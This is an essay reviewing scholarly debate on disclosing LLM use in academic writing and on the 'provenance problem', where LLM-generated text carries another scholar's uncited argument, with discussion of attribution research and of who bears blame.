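In his talk, Koplin agrees with the first of these. He wants authors to question what an LLM gives them, and doubts that careless work needs a remedy specific to AI. Under the guidelines quoted in Cherwell's *New guidelines on AI usage in academic work emphasise human responsibility*, using an LLM should likewise "neither lower nor raise" the existing standard of responsibility. Porsdam Mann also comes close to Koplin's usefulness test. He says in an interview with Sjøgren (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to write scientific articles can be ethical*, that where an idea comes from doesn't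 matter as long as the idea advances science.

The second criterion is harder to reconcile with Koplin's test. Suppose a philosopher types one line into an LLM and gets back a new and valid argument, which she checks and publishes. Koplin counts producing whole arguments among the good uses of LLMs, and readers would learn something from this one. The guidelines would forbid her to publish it as her own unless her one line was a substantial contribution, which is doubtful. Koplin's test protects only knowledge, whereas the guidelines also protect the fair distribution of credit.

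Koplin says in the talk that journals should not block uses of language models that serve the goals of academia, and ideally should not discourage them by requiring disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with the comment he signed, which called for publishers to make disclosure compulsory. He may have accepted that recommendation for the sake of a joint paper, and "ideally" suggests that he could tolerate a requirement. He doesn't object to disclosure as such. On his title slide, he says that he made the artwork with two image generators and that the words are his, "except 'Rotbbo'".

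The guidelines call for much less disclosure than the comment did. In their template statement, authors declare that "any use" of generative AI follows ethical guidelines, that every author contributed substantially, and that somebody has thoroughly vetted the work. An author who never used an LLM could sign it, so it would embarrass nobody, but readers can't tell from it whether AI was involved. The acknowledgement criterion goes further. Porsdam Mann told Sjøgren that authors must always acknowledge LLM use, and must say which model they used and how if readers need this to evaluate or reproduce the work. He no longer wanted them to document every prompt, because he thought this would lead them to use LLMs in secret.

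Others find this too lax. *Artificial intelligence-assisted academic writing* adopts the three criteria but asks authors to disclose exactly how they used AI and where in the manuscript.

### Whether authors disclose when asked

The best evidence on how disclosure rules work in practice comes from He and Bu. In 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025, they found that AI-assisted writing grew whether or not a journal had a policy. They searched far fewer papers for disclosures and found only 76. For early 2025, they put the ratio of AI-assisted writing to disclosure at about 40 to 1. With 0.43 percent of papers disclosing, that implies an AI-assisted writing rate of about 17 percent. The ratio is rough because their method estimates the amount of AI-assisted text in a large group of papers and can't classify individual papers.

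Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, but about 70 percent of the journals had one. Unless those journals published an unusually small share of the papers in the sample, their authors were no more likely to disclose than anyone else.

But the count of 76 is probably too low. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while many journals want them in a separate section before the references. Some authors also didn't have to disclose their AI use, since the Nature journals, for example, exempt AI-assisted copy-editing. Publishers' own figures are higher. According to *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, up to 6 percent of submissions to the JAMA Network's medical journals disclosed AI use, and a study of 49 journals in the BMJ Group found 5.7 percent in 2024. Even these are well below most estimates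 of how many authors use LLMs.

He and Bu suggest that many authors don't disclose AI use because they don't know the rules or fear that reviewers will think less of them, and they describe this silence as cautious. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, disagrees. "I would describe it as a lie," he says in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, and he compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. He wants publishers to drop vague exemptions for "light editing" and to retract papers with clearly improper AI use more quickly. Glynn is right about authors who know the rule and break it, but not about those whose journal told them they needn't mention copy-editing, and dropping the exemption would at least make it clear who is lying.

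### Voluntary disclosure or a declaration from everyone

Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same vagueness. They used to support compulsory disclosure, but now think authors should decide for themselves whether to mention an LLM that only improved the grammar, style or readability of their own text. They argue that nobody acknowledges a spelling checker, that a blanket statement that ChatGPT helped doesn't let readers identify which sentences to distrust, and that editors can't enforce compulsory disclosure. They also argue that a reviewer who learns that an author used an LLM may guess that English is her second language and judge her more harshly. They would give authors an optional checkbox, which nobody else would see until after publication.

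The worry about reviewers is a good reason to hide the answer from them until they have finished their reviews. The argument from enforcement is weaker, because editors can't easily detect hidden conflicts of interest either, and journals rightly ask about those. The proposal also depends on a firm line between revising a text and adding to it, which its authors don't keep to. Their suggested checkbox categories include summarising content and finding examples, and an LLM that finds an example for a paper has added to it.

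Some want authors to disclose more. Kendall, for example, would require them to submit all their prompts and the LLM's output. In one case Kendall describes, an academic published several articles on seemingly unrelated topics. A typical acknowledgement said that ChatGPT had partly generated the article and that the author had edited it. Readers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had written 1 percent of the article or all of it.

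Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, discuss this case and reject Kendall's remedy for ordinary help with writing. Three of the four had signed the 2023 comment, which called for prompts and outputs to be included in an appendix as standard practice. They now think that dishonest authors would not declare the LLM, and that honest ones might spend hours collecting hundreds of prompts that no reviewer has time to read. Scholars might also stop asking an LLM naive or unpopular questions if strangers would see them. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from a study of people who share LLM accounts, some of whom avoided personal or speculative topics because others might read the record.

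They would still have every author make a short declaration, including those who used no AI. Authors would choose one of three options: no generative AI, copy-editing only, or substantive use, which they would then describe. They would need to disclose prompts only where readers need them to assess the research, for example if an LLM analysed the data. Because everyone would have to choose an option, nobody could conceal AI use just by saying nothing, which answers Glynn's complaint about vague exemptions.

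Universal declarations only partly answer Koplin's objection. Earp and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which readers thought less of a text, or trusted its author less, once they knew AI had helped. Requiring everyone to declare might weaken that reaction by making AI use look normal, but nobody has shown that it does. Until then, a scholar who used an LLM well and says so may fare worse than one who used it badly and declares no use. Hiding the declaration from reviewers, as Hosseini and colleagues propose, would protect the honest scholar while the journal decides, but not from readers' reactions after publication.

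*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* points out that nobody can fully verify that an LLM's text credits its sources, so readers deserve a warning when one has been used. This reason for disclosure applies even to careful authors. But readers still won't know whose idea they are reading if the author doesn't know either.

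## Ideas that pass through a model without their source

### An unread paper

Suppose some scholars are stuck on a section of an essay. They type fragments of their argument into ChatGPT and get back a clear paragraph that seems to say exactly what they meant. They edit it lightly and add it to the essay. But the paragraph closely follows the argument of an obscure 1975 paper by Smith that was in ChatGPT's training text. The scholars have never heard of Smith and ChatGPT doesn't mention her, so they don't cite her.

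Earp, Koplin and two colleagues open their 2025 preprint with this example. They call it the provenance problem, in which an idea in LLM-written text has lost its link to the scholar it came from. The scholars who used ChatGPT didn't mean to deceive anyone, and they may even have disclosed that they used it. They also can't tell how much they owe to Smith. They might have reached a different argument if they had kept struggling with the paragraph, but they can't find out now that they have read ChatGPT's version.

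The same four authors published a two-page version, "LLM use in scholarly writing poses a provenance problem", in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It keeps Smith and the main argument. Berry's critical reply from December 2025, *Provenance Anxiety*, quotes its acknowledgements, where the authors say they used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help edit and shorten a longer draft. The preprint uses the term "epistemic justice", whereas Berry quotes "epistemic fairness" from the published version. That version also explains that the source is so hard to find because training spreads the influence of each text across billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes.

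Something like the Smith case does happen. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by LLMs and asked them to look for existing work that each one resembled. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, matching its methods one to one, or borrowed from it significantly. None of these documents acknowledged its source. The researchers who wrote the source papers checked the matches. The LLMs in this study wrote whole research documents, so the rate may be lower for a scholar who wants help with one paragraph.

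Users can make the problem worse by asking the model whether an idea is new. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, notes that LLMs usually report that a search found nothing rather than claim a discovery. The user then announces the result as new.

### How the idea got in

How much the scholars are to blame depends on how Smith's argument reached the paragraph. They may have uploaded her article along with twenty others and never read it properly. That is a familiar kind of negligence, and Earp and colleagues regard the LLM as incidental to it. Or ChatGPT may have found the article by searching the web or a database. The argument could then be traced to Smith, at least in theory, so the missing citation is a correctable fault in the tool or in the scholars' checking.

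The hard case is when Smith's argument comes from the model's parameters. The scholars didn't supply her paper and ChatGPT didn't search for it, so there is no record to consult. It may even be unclear whether Smith influenced the output. Earp and colleagues compare her paper with two other sources. The Bible appears so often in training text that an LLM can reproduce it word for word, which leaves no doubt about the source. Theoth­er is Jones (2005), an imaginary paper that is supposed to be well known in a small field. An LLM is unlikely to recite it, but if the output reflects its core ideas, Jones probably contributed to that output. Smith's paper is one obscure article among millions, and the model might have produced the same argument even if she had never written it.

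If it would have, the case looks more like two people having the same idea independently, and it is hard to say that anyone used Smith's work. So Jones has a stronger complaint than Smith. This is awkward because Jones is already well known in her field and Smith is the one who needs the citation.

In principle, one could find out by retraining the model without Smith's paper, many times because training involves chance, and checking whether the paragraph still appeared. Nobody will do that for one paragraph of an essay. Other methods estimate the answer with less computation, but Silvello (2026) writes in *Data Citation for Large Language Models* that they are still computationally demanding and approximate, produce nothing like a scholarly citation, and are realistic only for open models with documented training data. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), who propose a new method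 in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call the question "a fundamental open problem".

Looking for similar text is easier but also has limits. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces outputs back to trillions of training tokens by finding verbatim matches. In tests on computer code reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it did badly on longer snippets with renamed variables. It would presumably also miss an argument that an LLM had reworded.

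Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried something closer to the Smith case. They trained nine LLMs on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, asked the models questions about them, and tested whether software could find the article behind each answer. Their best method put a correct source among its first ten guesses 52 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the best ordinary text search. It only had to choose from a few thousand known candidates. Finding a supporting article also doesn't show that it shaped the answer. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that the training examples with the most influence on a factual answer may not state the fact.

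### What disclosure can't repair

People were losing track of their sources long before LLMs. Cryptomnesia is when someone reproduces an idea they have come across before but believes it is their own. Earp and colleagues say it can wrong people in two ways: someone gets unearned credit, and perhaps a job or promotion as a result, and someone else loses the credit they deserve.

Disclosure deals with the unearned credit. Suppose the scholars attach every prompt, ChatGPT's unedited paragraph and a record of their changes, which Earp and colleagues think would be impractical. Readers could then see that the argument came from ChatGPT, and wouldn't admire the scholars for inventing it. But Smith's name would still be missing, and a longer appendix wouldn't supply it, because the scholars don't know it.

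The preprint nevertheless includes a sample statement in which authors warn that the LLM's training data may have contained similar published work. Earp and colleagues admit that this won't restore the missing citation, so it doesn't help Smith. They recommend it so that readers know not to take the text's originality for granted.

Omitting Smith's name also hurts other researchers, because nothing then leads them to García's objection or Müller's refinement. The scholars may publish the 1975 version without correcting its error.

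This harm doesn't depend on where ChatGPT got the argument. If it arrived at Smith's reasoning by chance, Smith may have no complaint, but García's objection still applies and readers are just as unlikely to find it. That should be reason enough, by Koplin's test of useful knowledge, to search the literature before publishing an LLM's argument.

### Who is to blame

A person can also pass on an idea without its source. Suppose the scholars ask a senior colleague for advice instead of ChatGPT. He read Smith decades ago and has forgotten her, but her argument shapes his advice and ends up in their essay. Earp and colleagues accept that such cases may be common, and that thanking the colleague doesn't give Smith credit.

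They see two differences when an LLM takes the colleague's place. First, a single LLM advises far more people than any professor. Second, the scholars can fairly pass some of the blame to a colleague who presented Smith's idea as his own, but they can't pass it to ChatGPT, because punishing an LLM would be absurd and an apology from it would mean nothing. The scholars may deserve some blame for using an LLM when they knew the risk, but nobody bears the colleague's share, which leaves another responsibility gap.

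The gap in blame may be smaller than Earp and colleagues suggest. The colleague has honestly forgotten that the idea came from Smith, so he is hardly to blame either, and little blame is lost when an LLM replaces him. A careless colleague would be more to blame, but he should be compared with an LLM case in which someone was also careless. That could be the AI developers. Earp and colleagues ask whether developers have a duty to improve attribution, and if they do and neglect it, they can bear the share of blame that would have been the colleague's.

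Hosseini and Resnik want to put the responsibility on the user. According to Northwestern University, their 2026 commentary recommends revising definitions of research misconduct to say that a person can commit it while using generative AI. Hosseini's reason is that someone who does no background research and doesn't review the output carefully may never learn that the tool has plagiarised. This is fair to the lazy user. But the scholars might have searched for a week and missed Smith's paper because no database includes it. A researcher found guilty of misconduct can lose her funding, her job or even her degree, which would be a harsh penalty for missing a paper that no reasonable search would have found. The proposal gives authors a strong reason to search, but it leaves open who has wronged Smith if they search properly and still don't find her paper.

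Radu and Rocher (2026) also hold researchers responsible in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, a letter in the same journal. They argue that LLMs can't be accountable for the choices of developers and users, so authors must answer for every claim and credit ideas to the people who had them. This is hard to dispute as a general rule, but authors can follow it only if they know whose ideas they are using, and the scholars in the example don't.

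Radu and Rocher's more distinctive point is that some researchers lose more credit than others. Researchers cite work led by women less than comparable work led by men, and they often cite an established scholar's follow-up instead of the less prominent original. Earp and colleagues had left open whether LLMs hide everyone's sources equally. Radu and Rocher's evidence is about human citation, so it doesn't settle this, but it gives some reason to expect that LLMs hide some people's sources more than others'. If a model learns mostly from texts that discuss the famous follow-up, the follow-up is in Jones's position and the original is in Smith's.

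Earp and colleagues suggest that authors treat LLM text as a draft and check it against the literature, using plagiarism software, search tools such as Scite and Elicit, or another LLM. The plagiarism software is the weakest of these, because Gupta and Pruthi found that automated detectors were inadequate at catching ideas deliberately plagiarised with an LLM. Berry objects that using AI to verify AI leads to an infinite regress. It would if the author had to trust the second tool's output, but if Elicit finds Smith's article, she can end the regress by reading the article herself.

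Mossel asks authors to make the same check, and adds two measures that don't depend on them. AI companies might have to stop training on scientific work until their models attribute it reliably, or researchers might wait longer before releasing their papers to the public. Waiting would protect later researchers in Smith's position, but it has a serious drawback, because it also keeps their results from everyone who would have read them.

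### Priority and provenance

In *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance*, the physics blogger 4gravitons questions whether citations ever recorded where ideas came from, arguing that they record priority, or who published first. Physicists speak of Yang–Mills theory because Yang and Mills published it. Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and done most of the key calculations, but he didn't publish them because he thought the theory couldn't describe the real world. There is evidence that Yang had read a letter from Pauli about it. Authors mention helpful conversations in the acknowledgements, which nobody counts when hiring.

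This is a good objection to the idea that LLMs have broken a system that used to work. But it doesn't weaken Smith's claim to credit, and may even strengthen it. She published first, so by the rule of priority the scholars ought to cite her whether or not her paper influenced ChatGPT. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on LLM data, argues that searching for sources after an LLM has answered only finds texts that justify the answer, not its true origin. That limitation doesn't matter for priority, which requires only an earlier text with the same argument.

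Credit for having an idea first depends on somebody remembering who had it. According to 4gravitons, authors who leave out the original source get emails or reviewer requests asking them to cite it. But nobody will send an email about a forgotten paper from 1975 unless Smith does so herself. A reader commenting on the post prefers to cite whatever best helps people understand the topic, which is a different reason to look for earlier work. On that view, the scholars might do better to cite Müller's improved version of the argument.

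Berry goes further and calls complete attribution a myth. Scholars build their ideas from half-remembered books, classes and conference conversations, and if they listed everything they had read, the bibliography would be longer than the article. He draws on Roland Barthes, the French critic who wrote that a text is "a tissue of citations" with no single origin. In Berry's view, LLMs only make this obvious, and the worry about them is selective, since nobody has to declare using a search engine or a spelling checker. He thinks that once scholars accept that authorship is a construct, provenance will no longer be an ethical crisis, only a question of how to organise academic credit.

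Berry is right that most intellectual debts go unrecorded, and Earp and colleagues concede much of this when they say that a lot of LLM output is too generic to belong to anyone. But that doesn't mean no debt is worth recording. A philosopher can't name everyone who taught her to reason, but she can say whose argument she uses in her third section, if she knows. García's objection is also a good one, regardless of what Barthes was right about.

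Berry also proposes tracking a text through all its versions, as programmers do with Git. This would show what the scholars wrote and what ChatGPT wrote, but it would not lead anyone to Smith, because her argument was already in the model when the first version began.

### Whether Koplin changed his mind

Before 2025, Koplin had suggested that copying from an LLM takes credit from nobody. He said in his 2023 talk that the user isn't "appropriating any (real) agent's writings", but he presented this as one of two possible answers, not quite as his own view. He committed himself further on the slide that exempts LLMs from the complaint about misplaced prestige, and again in his 2024 article for The Conversation, *AI-assisted writing is quietly booming in academic journals*, where he contrasted copying from AI with plagiarising humans.

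The 2025 preprint is compatible with most of this. ChatGPT still has no claim to credit, and the responsibility gap depends on its not being a moral agent. But where Koplin earlier asked whether the copier takes anything from the LLM, he and his co-authors now ask whether she takes anything from the scholars whose work trained it, and they answer that she may. This refines his view of LLMs, but the remark on the slide needs revising, because prestige that should have been Smith's or Jones's can go to someone else. Earp and colleagues don't present this as a retraction. They cite Koplin's 2023 article for the view that asking whether something is plagiarism may oversimplify matters.

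The reason for caring about credit has changed more. In the talk, misplaced credit was bad because it hindered useful knowledge. In the preprint, it also wrongs Smith "in her capacity as a knower", a phrase from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice. The two reasons can conflict. Suppose that Smith's argument was sound, that García never found an error, and that everyone had forgotten the argument until ChatGPT put it in the scholars' essay. By the standard of useful knowledge, the essay has done some good, since in 2023 Koplin counted the revival of lost ideas in favour even of ordinary plagiarism. But Smith has still lost her credit, which the preprint treats as a wrong. By the standard of useful knowledge, that loss would be bad only if the misplaced credit did harm later.

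At the end of the preprint, Earp and colleagues wonder whether academia should care less about individual credit and instead reward people and machines for producing knowledge together. They cite Koplin's 2023 article for this too. Berry is sympathetic to the idea but thinks it fits poorly with a paper about attribution. He has a point, because if careers no longer depended on credit, Smith would lose much less by going uncited. But universities still hire people for what they have published, and even if they stopped, readers of the scholars' essay would need a way to find out about García.
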